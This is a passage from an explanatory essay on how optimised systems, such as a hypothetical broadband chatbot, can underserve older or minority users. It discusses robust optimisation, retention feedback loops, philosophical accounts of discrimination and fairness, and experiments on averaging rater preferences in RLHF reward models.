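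This protection depends on the loss the company records. If the company counts silence as success, it records a loss of zero for the 74-year-old woman who gave up on her bill, and DRO leaves her out.

### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tried the method on people using autocomplete, which suggests words as someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, each estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard-American English. They used five mixtures of the two dialects, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets, and trained two models on each mixture, one in the ordinary way and one with DRO.

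They then recruited 1,000 crowd workers, 50 for each combination of model and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets with the help of one model, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO and 3.7 with ordinary training, and retention was 85% and 70%. For the majority dialect, both measures were slightly lower with DRO. If those retention rates lasted, then by the steady-state formula the minority group would level off at 6.7 times its arrivals per round with DRO, twice the 3.3 times it would reach with ordinary training.

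Real people gave the ratings, but Hashimoto and colleagues fed the answers into their model to simulate the changes from round to round, because a live experiment would have been too expensive. They measured retention by a yes on a survey after ten tweets, which is much easier to give than months of use. They also assigned the dialects, so a worker may not have spoken the one they typed. The experiment shows that DRO can make a system more useful for text like the minority's, but it provides little evidence about whether neglected users really leave and no direct evidence about age.

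With DRO, workers typing the minority dialect were unexpectedly more satisfied than those typing the majority one. Their comments suggested they valued help with slang more than help with common words. So even in an experiment designed to study satisfaction, the loss the researchers minimised was an imperfect proxy for it.

### When noise looks like a minority

A customer who appears to ask twelve questions may be struggling with a bad chatbot, but she may also be a prankster, or a logging fault may have joined two chats together. Any of these can produce a high loss. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data weakens their guarantee and that someone could deliberately create cases that resemble a neglected minority. They also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the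 groups that have suffered discrimination.

The problem with noise was serious in practice. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served demographic group, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. When they removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training cases that were hardest to fit, DRO became accurate and stable. It deteriorated again when they gave a fifth of the remaining cases the wrong label.

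Their remedy is to set aside the small fraction of cases with the highest losses at each step and apply DRO to the rest. This made DRO more accurate and stable, but it relies on the hardest cases being mostly errors. If a few older customers had the worst chats, the company could discard the cases of people it meant to protect. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of methods that work without full data on people's groups, still list sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of this approach. They warn that the "least advantaged group" it finds may consist mainly of misclassified cases.

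### Fairness rules that equalise the wrong thing

A company that does know its users' groups could impose a fairness rule in every round instead. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same retention equation to show that this can backfire. In their main setting, a system accepts people whose score is above a threshold, and users become more likely to leave as the system makes more errors about their group. They compared four rules:

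- the same threshold for both groups
- the same acceptance rate for both groups (statistical parity)
- the same rate of wrongly accepting unqualified people (a version of equal opportunity)
- the same average loss for both groups

Under each of the first three, and some assumptions about how the scores are distributed, a group whose share starts to fall keeps losing share. The ratio of the two groups, a and b, tends towards

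(arrivals of a / arrivals of b) × (1 − retention of b) / (1 − retention of a).

With the numbers in the table above, this is (100/100) × 0.4/0.1 = 4, the ratio of 1,000 to 250.

The rules cause trouble because they prevent the company from choosing the best threshold for each group separately. If it could, the size of one group wouldn't affect the errors made about the other. Instead, it has to compromise between the groups, and a company that minimises total errors will choose a compromise that suits the larger one. As that group grows, the compromise moves further in its favour.

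Only the fourth rule kept the groups in proportion to their arrivals, because in this model people leave in response to their losses. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave. The broadband company would break this principle if it gave every customer two answers, since customers leave over unsolved problems. Even the right rule guarantees only the proportions. If the company made the chatbot so bad for younger users that their retention also fell to 0.6, each group would settle at 250, and the groups would be balanced without anyone being better served.

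Zhang and colleagues tested their results on synthetic data and on a standard dataset about people's incomes. That dataset has no record of anyone leaving a service, so they had to assume the retention rule there too.

Fairness rules do better in other models. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, studied a lender whose decisions change its applicants' later credit scores. They found conditions under which a policy that gives more weight to fairness ends up both fairer and less costly to the lender, once each policy has changed the population it serves. But if the lender measures its cost by its errors, some of the improvement can come from applicants becoming less creditworthy.

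### Evidence from real services

Recent studies of real services give more support to the claim that badly served users leave than to the rest of the loop. None of them concerns chatbots or older users.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They compared listeners who mostly chose popular items with listeners who mostly chose niche ones, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche listeners left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular items. It isn't possible to tell from the logs whether poor recommendations caused the difference.

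To study the full loop, they fitted a model to the data and simulated it, and the niche listeners dropped out. In their model, this happens when the majority's share exceeds a threshold, which can change over time. One simulated service started with equal groups and a threshold of 53%, so it seemed on course to keep everybody. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche group disappeared. Early figures from a real service could also wrongly suggest that both groups will stay.

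Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, found a similar pattern of departures on a dating platform in Japan. Users with few matches were much less likely to log in the following month, and the first few matches made the most difference. In a simulation based on the platform's data, giving users exposure in proportion to their chances of matching retained fewer people than maximising matches, because matches were so rare that spreading exposure produced very few. Directing matches to the users whose retention would benefit most worked best, which fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to look at what makes people leave.

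The closest thing to a live test is a trial on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service where recruiters message candidates. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, randomly assigned about 6,000 recruiters to see either the usual ranking, which maximised matches, or one that moved up candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages. Over four weeks in late 2025, the odds of leaving were about 4% lower for candidates shown to recruiters with the new ranking. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128), and many candidates appeared in both rankings, which makes the two groups harder to compare. Ute and colleagues also didn't check whether the candidates they moved up actually received more messages. The trial therefore doesn't show whether better service would have kept these candidates, and it didn't include retraining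 the system on those who remained.

There is also evidence that disadvantaged users sometimes stay. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) studies drivers who advertise on an online platform, and treats a driver as having left if no new reviews appeared by December 2018. Minority drivers were more likely than others to continue, and minority newcomers were no more likely to quit than other newcomers. People may put up with worse treatment if they have no better alternative. An older broadband customer who would otherwise face a long wait on the telephone might keep returning to a chatbot that rarely helps her, and the company would record her as a loyal user.

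## What makes the result unfair, and how it differs from explicit discrimination

Two people could accept every number so far and still disagree about whether the broadband company treats its older customers unfairly, because one might object only if somebody at the company wanted the gap, and the other only if the company's rule used age. Both would object to a company that turned older people away because it disliked them, so their complaints are easy to confuse. With an optimised system, one complaint can be justified without the other.

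### Intention, knowledge and the use of age

Here are five questions about each of the four ways to share the 2,000 answers.

| | Two-answer limit | Cheapest first | Age forecast | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is age in the rule? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does age cause the treatment? | Only through the number of questions | Only through the number of questions | Yes, directly | No |
| Does anyone mean to harm older customers? | No | No | No | No |
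| Does anyone know about the gap? | Only if someone compares results by age | Only if someone compares results by age | The company at least knows that it ranks customers by age | There is no gap |
| Do customers with the same need have the same chance? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

An engineer wanted to solve as many problems as possible but couldn't see what each customer needed, so he put age into the forecast. He had nothing against older customers, didn't intend to harm them, and would have dropped age if he'd had better information. Even so, older customers came last because of their age, however quick their questions were.

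A manager could also introduce the two-answer limit because he wants older customers to leave. The limit would still be the same for everyone and have the same results as one chosen innocently, but the manager would intend harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* has a similar example, in which an employer who wants to get rid of women fires everyone shorter than 5 feet 10 inches.

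The article starts by defining discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means. On the motivational reading, the trait must be among the agent's reasons, though no ill will is necessary. An employer who fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take time off after a pregnancy is discriminating by sex, even if he only wants a full staff. The age forecast is discrimination in the same way. On the explanatory reading, the trait only has to explain the disadvantage. The two-answer limit and cheapest first would then count too, since older customers do worse under them because they are more likely to be long askers.

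One obvious way to test whether age caused the woman's treatment is to ask how she would have been treated at 34. If she had still needed six answers, cheapest first would have treated her no differently. But if she had grown up with online accounts, she might have needed only two answers and received both. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, objects that this kind of test risks being circular, because to apply it we must already have decided which other facts about a person to change along with the trait.

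An unintended gap between groups can still result from a deliberate choice. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) traces gaps in the allocation of scarce public resources to deliberate policy choices about whom to put first. The broadband company made this kind of choice when it decided to count every solved problem as 1, no matter how many answers it took.

### A model that learns age from writing style

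Suppose the company deletes its customers' dates of birth and trains a model to predict, from the first message, how many answers each customer will need. The model learns to predict long chats for people who open with "Dear Sir or Madam". Suppose also that the greeting predicts need only because the writer is probably old, so older customers with quick questions use it as often as those with long ones.

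If writing style identified age perfectly, customers would get the same results as under the age forecast, even though age would no longer be in the rule.

Deciding whether the greeting is a proxy for age is harder than it looks. *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts the existing answers into three groups.

- Statistical tests look at how the neutral trait makes its predictions. In one version, from Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, a trait is a proxy for age if it stops being useful once we know the person's age.
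- Explanatory tests ask why the trait and the group go together. The trait is a proxy if the link comes from a history of discrimination or injustice.
- Intentional tests ask whether somebody used the trait in order to pick out the group.

The greeting is a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's test, because it predicts long chats only by revealing age. It probably isn't one on an explanatory test, since older people may simply have learned to write letters that way. The number of questions isn't a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's test, because it predicts cost at any age. But an explanatory test might count it as a proxy if older people ask more questions because companies spent decades designing online services without them in mind. Neither trait is a proxy on an intentional test.

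Hellman argues that we can't choose between these tests just by studying the concept of a proxy. When we call a trait a proxy for age, we are saying that we should treat its use like the use of age itself, and whether we should depends on why using age is wrong. If using age is wrong because people deserve to be treated according to their own needs and not their group's average, then sorting users by greeting is as bad as sorting them by date of birth.

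She also points out that moral and legal norms restrict the use of protected traits even when using them is rational. So the company can't defend itself just by showing that its age forecast is accurate. Deleting the greeting from the data isn't enough either, because a model trained to predict the same thing will find other features that correlate with age. Because the model has no motive, its behaviour is hard to fit into theories of discrimination that start from an agent's reasons.

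Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen's *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025) proposes a third category, "non-direct discrimination", for important cases of this kind. The category suits a perfect proxy, which affects everyone in a group and nobody outside it. With a perfect proxy for age, the discrimination doesn't look direct because no one has used age explicitly, but the outcome is the same as if they had. It is harder to say which category applies when the proxy is less accurate.

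### A company that finds the gap and keeps the system

Now suppose the company uses cheapest first, and an analyst breaks down the results by age for the first time. The managers learn that the chatbot helps a much smaller share of older customers than of younger ones, and they keep the chatbot as it is.

The rule and the harm are the same as the week before. The managers still don't want the gap, since they would be delighted if older customers asked fewer questions and the total went up. But they now know about the gap, and from this point on they are choosing it over the alternatives.

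How bad that choice is depends on the alternatives. The company could put older long askers ahead of younger ones without lowering the total, but the younger ones' chance of help would then fall from one in three to zero. The managers might therefore have a decent reason to refuse. They would have no such reason to keep the two-answer limit in a week when the company had answers to spare.

People who agree that equality matters may still disagree about whether the managers must act. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit considers people who have honestly tried to distribute something equally but whose procedure has "innocently failed". They have a reason to correct the result if they think unequal results are bad in themselves, but not if they wanted equality only to avoid favouritism. A company would be in this position if it gave everyone two answers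 because that seemed fair, then found that it had helped far more of one group than of the other.

### Accounts of wrongful discrimination

Philosophers usually explain why discrimination is wrong by saying that it disrespects people, demeans them or harms them. On all three accounts, a company that despises its older customers and gives them worse service for that reason acts wrongly, but the accounts differ on the chatbot.

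Larry Alexander's early disrespect account held that the wrong lies in acting on the false belief that some people have less moral worth than others. None of the four policies requires such a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out Benjamin Eidelson's broader account, on which respecting people as equals means trying to find out what their interests are and giving those interests equal weight. The company could reply that it counts every solved problem as 1, whoever had it. But if it never checked how well the chatbot served older customers, it made little effort to learn their interests.

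Oddly, this means that managers who study the gap, think hard about the people it disadvantages and then keep the system may show more respect than managers who never looked. If they study it and don't care, they may show less. Eidelson wouldn't count cheapest first as discrimination, because he reserves the word for cases where the trait is part of someone's reasons. But he thinks there can still be good reasons for the law to forbid neutral rules that harm some groups more than others.

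Hellman argued in earlier work that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether treatment is demeaning depends on how it is best interpreted against its social background, not on the agent's intent or whether the victim felt insulted. The agent must also have power over the victim, as a company often does over a customer with a bill she can't understand. A published rule that put older customers last could easily be interpreted as meaning that they aren't worth the company's time. It's much harder to interpret a "cheapest first" rule that way.

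Hellman argues separately that neutral rules can be wrong because they "compound" an earlier injustice. If some older customers need six answers because employers once refused to train them on computers, a policy that puts them last for needing six makes that injustice worse. But if the reason is failing eyesight, there may be no earlier injustice to compound.

Harm accounts cover the chatbot most easily, since a policy can harm people without a motive or a message. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, and it counts the combined effect of many small acts across a society. All three policies that leave a gap could be wrong on this view. But one unexplained bill is a small harm, one company contributes little to the position of older people in general, and many older customers are better off than many younger ones. Another objection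 is that discrimination can seem wrong even when it does no harm. Some people would still object to a rule that turned older customers away because of the age forecast, even if a helpful adviser phoned each of them and solved the problem just as quickly.

Sophia Moreau's suggestion fits the story of the woman and her bill better. She argues that people who adopt a neutral rule without meaning to disadvantage anyone can still be negligent, because they fail to treat the interests of those it hurts as equal to their own or other people's. Andrea Sangiovanni similarly describes indirect discrimination as expressing indifference. On these views, the company is at fault because it set a target for the total and never checked whom that total left out. Its failure to notice is then part of the complaint and doesn't excuse it, at least if it could easily have found out.

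In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) concludes that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain indirect and algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain standard cases of direct discrimination. He thinks a single account of the wrong is unlikely to succeed. The chatbot case supports this view, because the age forecast is objectionable partly for how it sorts people, while the two-answer limit is objectionable mostly for its effects on them.

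### Sen's objection to maximising a total

Even if the company discriminates against nobody, it may distribute its answers unfairly. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen objected to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being, for reasons that apply closely to the chatbot.

Sen imagines dividing a fixed income between two people. One has a disability and gets half as much well-being from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose, for illustration, that the total income is 100 and that an income of x gives the disabled person √x units of well-being and the other person 2√x.

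| Division (disabled person / other person) | Disabled person's well-being | Other person's well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 (highest total) | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 50 / 50 (equal incomes) | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| 80 / 20 (equal well-being) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The disabled person loses twice when income is divided to give the highest total utility, because they get less out of each unit of income and also receive fewer units. Sen doesn't claim that this happens to everyone who is badly off, only to people who are also harder to help. Sometimes the worse-off person would gain more from an extra unit, and then a utilitarian would favour them.

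Long askers are less efficient in Sen's sense, since they need six answers to solve one problem. The double loss is clearest under the age forecast, where older customers need more answers than younger ones (4.4 on average against 2.4) and receive fewer (0.4 against 2.4). Under the cheapest first policy, both age groups happen to receive two answers per customer on average, but with a budget of 1,600 long askers would receive no answers.

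Sen also complains that, for a utilitarian, even the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality. The age forecast, for example, leads to only 18 more solved problems than the two-answer limit, and it does so by leaving older customers worse off.

Utilitarians such as the philosopher Richard Hare and the economist John Harsanyi argued that giving everyone's interests equal weight means maximising the total benefit. On this view, helping one user who asks many questions at the expense of three who ask few would itself be unfair to the three. Sen answers that if people were all alike, giving equal weight to each extra benefit would also leave them equally well off. Because people differ, it can leave some worse off than others, and it isn't obvious that giving their interests equal weight means only weighing each extra benefit equally.

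A utilitarian could also say that the company is wrong to count every solved problem as 1. If the woman will lose her telephone line unless someone explains the bill, and the man only wants a discount, solving her problem may do more than three times as much good. The company would then maximise the total by serving her first. This is a good reply when the stakes really differ. But Sen warns against raising the value of someone's benefit merely because we think they should have priority. "Utility" would then no longer describe how much anyone gains, and the utilitarian would be right only by definition.

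The most familiar reply, that resources have diminishing returns, does little for long askers. An extra £100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising the total often favours the poor. Similarly, the company has no reason to give a third answer to somebody who needed two. But in the example, a long asker's first five answers achieve nothing and the sixth solves the whole problem. Her returns increase, a case that Sen mentions in a footnote as raising "deeper difficulties". She would do better if partial help counted for something.

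### Priority for the worse off

Parfit gives a different reason not to simply maximise total benefit. His Priority View, now usually called prioritarianism, holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarians often favour people who are badly off because they tend to be easier to help, but prioritarians favour them "even if they are harder to help", as users who ask more questions are.

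The view doesn't settle how much priority such people should have. To move a long asker ahead of the short askers, the company would have to give her benefit more than three times the weight of theirs. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues from cases in which the worse-off person's benefit is only slightly smaller, and a ratio of three to one is a much harder test. Prioritarians also care about how well a person's life is going, not how well her chat is going, so they have no reason to put a rich 74-year-old woman ahead of a poor 34-year-old just because the older woman needs more answers.

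A max-min rule gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off, but the company would have to decide what to compare. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that if one person scores zero, the minimum is zero, whatever happens to everyone else. With 2,000 answers, somebody always goes without help, so every policy ties if the company compares final results. One way to break the tie is a rule that Sen calls leximin, which compares the worst-off people, then the second worst-off, and so on. If a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, leximin favours whichever policy leaves the fewest people at 0. Helping the people who need the fewest answers first achieves this, as does any other policy that solves as many problems.

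The answer changes if the company compares chances or age groups.

| What the company compares | Policy that does best for the worst off | Younger customers helped | Older customers helped | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's final result (leximin) | Cheapest first | 93% | 60% | 867 |
| Each customer's chance of help | Lottery | 71% | 71% | 714 |
| Each age group's success rate | Equal rates, serving short askers first within each group | 83% | 83% | 829 |

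The lottery gives the worst-off customers the highest possible chance of being helped. Helping everyone would take 2,800 answers, so giving every customer at least a chance p takes at least 2,800 × p answers. The company has only 2,000, so p can't exceed 2,000/2,800, or 71%. The equal-rates policy is better for each age group as a whole, but it leaves the 80 younger long askers with no chance. A company that says it wants to protect the worst off could therefore defend any of these policies, including the one that maximises the total.

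### The levelling-down objection

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others, so they can prefer the lottery even though it solves about 152 fewer problems than cheapest first. Critics often reply that if inequality is bad in itself, then taking away the better-off's advantage would be in one way an improvement, even if nobody gained. Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection. His example is a world where some people are blind, which would become more equal if everyone else went blind too.

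The company could level down in this sense by using cheapest first but turning younger customers away once it had helped 60% of them. Both groups would then have a success rate of 60%, but no older customer would be better off, and the company would solve only 600 problems while hundreds of answers went unused.

Compared with cheapest first, the lottery helps about 229 fewer short askers and 76 more long askers. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) distinguishes losses that make another group's gain possible from losses that only make the numbers equal, and calls the second kind "levelling down". The lottery's losses are the first kind, because every answer it takes from a short asker is available to someone else. Critics can still object to the size of the loss, since the lottery gives up about three solved problems for each one it gains.

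Egalitarians have an answer even to real levelling down. Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection gets much of its force from what he calls the Slogan, the assumption that one situation can't be worse than another if it is worse for nobody. He rejects it, partly because many people think it better if wrongdoers don't prosper, even when their prospering would hurt no one. He thinks equality matters to some extent but is not all that matters. He accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but denies that this is a reason to blind anybody.

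Parfit replied that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. We can agree that some outcomes are better without being better for anyone, and still find it hard to believe that everyone becoming equally badly off is good in any way. He thought the objection had considerable force but wasn't decisive. The company doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because Temkin also thinks it would be wrong to level down all things considered.

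The lottery is also an inefficient way to help older customers. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up" by setting a minimum standard for every group. If the company knew each customer's age and needs, it could guarantee a 70% success rate for older customers and still help 91% of the younger ones, without reducing the total number of problems solved. An 80% minimum would mean 27 fewer problems solved. The lottery means 152 fewer and raises the success rate for older customers to only 71%.

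Another proposal, from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), is to equalise results without leaving any group worse off than it would be with no fairness requirement. This would protect younger customers, but if the company starts out serving the customers who need the fewest answers first, it would also make the gap permanent. The company is already using all 2,000 answers as efficiently as it can, so helping more older customers would mean helping fewer younger ones unless it had more answers to give.

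### The case that the gap is fair

The best defence of cheapest first is that it treats equal needs equally. A long asker's chance of help doesn't depend on age, and the company would treat a younger group with the same needs in the same way. Closing the gap between age groups can break this principle. Under the equal-rates policy, an older long asker has a 71% chance of help and a younger one has none. The younger one could fairly object to being denied help because of a difference between two averages. The lottery avoids this problem, and *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* acknowledges that lotteries arguably offer a stronger kind of procedural fairness. But they do so by selecting people without regard to how many the company could have helped.

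However, the principle only requires the company to treat long askers like one another. It doesn't settle how to weigh them against short askers, and under cheapest first, the whole difference between the age groups comes from that decision. The company also partly determines how many answers customers need. If the chatbot's first reply is full of billing jargon, some customers will need six answers when two from a clearer chatbot would have been enough. Moreau describes how arrangements that look neutral can suit the circumstances of a dominant group and make other people's seem abnormal. A modest example would be a company that wrote its replies for confident users and then put everyone else last for asking too much.

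A defence specific to age is that everyone grows old. People keep the same race for life, but a 34-year-old who is quick with the chatbot now may be slow with it at 74. If everyone gets good service when young and poor service when old, nobody's life as a whole need go worse than anyone else's. Stypinska (2022), in *AI ageism*, agrees that ageism is the one prejudice that will affect everyone, though she is a critic of ageism. Parfit notes that Thomas Nagel and John Rawls compare whole lives. Philosophers who do so could see less injustice here than in a similar gap between men and women.

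But this defence assumes that each person gets better service when young and worse service when old, which isn't true of the customers in the example. The 74-year-old woman was 34 long before anyone had such a chatbot, so she never got the better service that is supposed to make up for the worse service she gets now. Some of today's younger customers won't live to 74, and those who do may find a system that serves them well. Disadvantages also accumulate over a lifetime, as Stypinska points out, so the burden would fall most heavily on people who had already had less.

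Whole lives may also be the wrong thing to compare. Parfit imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and paying for seaside holidays for the poor. He doesn't find it absurd to put the illness first, even though the rich have better lives overall and would gain less from the treatment. Someone who agrees could say that a customer who can't understand her bill has a claim to help now, however easily she managed at 34.

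The principle that people with equal needs should be treated equally is a serious defence of cheapest first, but it counts against the age forecast, which treats them differently because of their age. The only remaining argument for the forecast is that everyone grows old, which would be of little use to a 74-year-old who has one quick question and is treated as if they had many.

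## Experiments on language models: averaged feedback and guesses about the user

The broadband company neglected some customers because it could give only a limited number of answers. A chatbot with no such limit could still serve older users worse, either because the people who rated its answers during training wanted something different from what older users want, or because it responds differently to anyone who seems old. Researchers have tested both possibilities on language models, though rarely with age groups.

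### How many raters become one score

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a chatbot on human ratings. A language model writes two answers to the same message, and people called raters choose the one they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score highly.

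The reward model usually assumes that

chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is an answer's score. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is 1.39 higher, it is 80%.

Suppose raters compare a short explanation of a bill with a patient one that goes through it line by line. Eighty percent of raters always choose the short one, and the other 20% always choose the patient one. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the short answer ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher. It would learn the same scores if every rater chose the short answer four times out of five, so nobody can tell from the scores that one group consistently wants something else.

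The next step makes this worse. Developers train the chatbot to maximise

average score − β × distance from the original model,

where β sets how strongly the training discourages big changes. The best solution gives each answer a share proportional to its original share × e^(r/β). If the original model gave short and patient answers equally often, the results are:

| β | Short answers | Patient answers |
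|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | about one in a million |

With a small β, a four-to-one majority among the raters gets its way almost every time.

The short answer may not even be the one that gives raters the highest average satisfaction. Imagine that we could measure satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Short answer | Patient answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer short answers (80%) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
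| Raters who prefer patient answers (20%) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The patient answer is better on average because most raters barely mind it, while the short answer is nearly useless to the rest. But each rater says only which answer is better, not by how much, so the short answer still wins by 80% to 20%. In practice, people choose less consistently when they hardly care, so their choices do reveal some information about how strong their preferences are.

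A single reward model can account for some differences between people, because it scores an answer together with the conversation before it. If raters prefer patient answers after a customer has asked three questions, the reward model can learn that preference. But averaging removes the differences that don't show up in the conversation.

### Separate reward models

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested averaging with sixty simulated raters in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. Twenty raters preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, twenty preferred detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and twenty preferred technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Together they made 971 comparisons. A single reward model agreed with the raters' choices 46.9% of the time overall. Agreement was 56.2% for the group it matched best and 40.3% for the group it matched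 worst, a gap of 15.9 percentage points.

The researchers then sorted the raters into three clusters by the kinds of answers they had chosen, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Overall accuracy rose to 67.9% and the gap shrank to 9.6 points. The already best-served group gained 7.3 points, and the others gained 27.6 and 32.8. Every group could gain because the reward models don't share a limited resource, whereas in the broadband company's week, each extra answer for one customer meant one fewer for another.

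These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the single reward model did worse than guessing. It was also a very simple model trained on little data, and a better one might have predicted mixed preferences more accurately. Gopinadh and colleagues call the best-served group the "majority", but each group had 20 raters, so the experiment shows the effect of conflicting tastes but not of one group being outnumbered. They also didn't train a chatbot, and a company that did would still have to work out which of the three reward models suited a new customer.

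### Max-min training and small minorities

If the company knows which group each rater belongs to, it can train one chatbot with a max-min objective. It trains a reward model for each group, then adjusts the chatbot to raise whichever group's score is lowest. In the satisfaction example, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model, this would produce patient answers 89% of the time and give both groups an average satisfaction of 0.91.

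Max-min training works only if the company has a good estimate of what the worst-served group wants. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that it did poorly when that group was a small share of the raters. In their test on film reviews, the minority had to make up about 20% of the raters before its results came close to the majority's.

Each reward model is trained only on its own group's ratings, which is a problem for small groups. The theoretical upper limit on a model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. If a company has 10,000 ratings and 1% come from the minority, that group's reward model is trained on 100 ratings, and the limit on its error is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. Training then pushes the chatbot strongly towards pleasing the minority, based on a poor estimate of what they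 like.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore use everyone's ratings to learn which features of an answer people tend to care about, and each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. Brisk and patient customers both want the correct bill amount, so ratings from either group help train the reward model to identify correct answers.

One of their experiments resembles the chatbot example. A small language model solved school mathematics problems for two invented groups. Correctness made up 20% of each group's score for an answer. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority. The table shows the minority's average score under each method.

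| Minority's share | Max-min with separate reward models | Max-min with shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped a lot when the minority was 10% or less, and hurt slightly when it was 15% or 20%. Neither method came near the 0.42 that max-min training reached when the researchers gave it the true scoring formulas. The separate reward models did better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which a shortage of data can't explain, so some of the differences may be due to chance in the training.

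Formulas produced all the ratings, so these groups contained no people. But the results suggest that a company can't protect older users just by switching to a max-min objective if hardly any of its raters share those users' preferences. Distributionally robust optimisation, which protects groups nobody has identified, doesn't require labelling raters but has trouble with noisy data.

### Adaptive weights

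A compromise between the average and the max-min objective is to give every group some weight, but more to those doing badly. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, keep a running score h for each group and set its weight in proportion to

e^((1 − h) / 0.1).

If two groups have scores of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are 27% and 73%. A plain average would give them 50% each, and a max-min objective would give the second group 100%.

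The groups came from two real surveys, one covering people in different countries and the other covering US groups defined by traits such as religion, politics, income, education, race and region. Age isn't among the listed traits. The language model had to give a single answer to each survey question, for example by ranking the options from most to least popular, and its score for each group depended on how closely that answer matched the group's views. Because the surveys had gaps, a separate model predicted those views from the survey data.

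The results for one model, Llama 3.2 3B, on ranking the international survey's options show how an average can mislead:

| Training | Average over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.461 | 0.450 |
| Plain average | 0.526 | 0.417 |
| Max-min | 0.451 | 0.431 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.536 | 0.487 |

Training on the plain average raised the average score but lowered the worst-served country's, just as the broadband company's brisker style solved more problems overall but fewer for older customers. Every country counted equally in the average, so a group can lose out just by having unusual views, even if it isn't small.

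Surprisingly, max-min training also left the worst-served country lower than it started. Srewa and colleagues argue that the method discards useful information from every other group at each step.

Adaptive weights did not always help this much. The largest improvement for the worst-served group over plain averaging was 28%, with a different model on the same ranking task. When the models ranked options for the US groups, the improvement was between 2% and 10%. For the smallest model, max-min training did better than adaptive weights on one of the other tasks. All the models were small, and matching a group's opinions in a survey is very different from explaining a bill to one of its members.

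### Fairness rules for the reward model

A company could also keep a single reward model but require it to fit every group about equally well. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train the reward model to

minimise its prediction error, subject to |q_i − q_j| ≤ γ for every pair of groups i and j.

In the simplest version, q is the average probability that the reward model gives to the answer a group's raters preferred, and γ is the largest difference in q between groups that the developer will accept. If the difference exceeds γ, the training adds a penalty.

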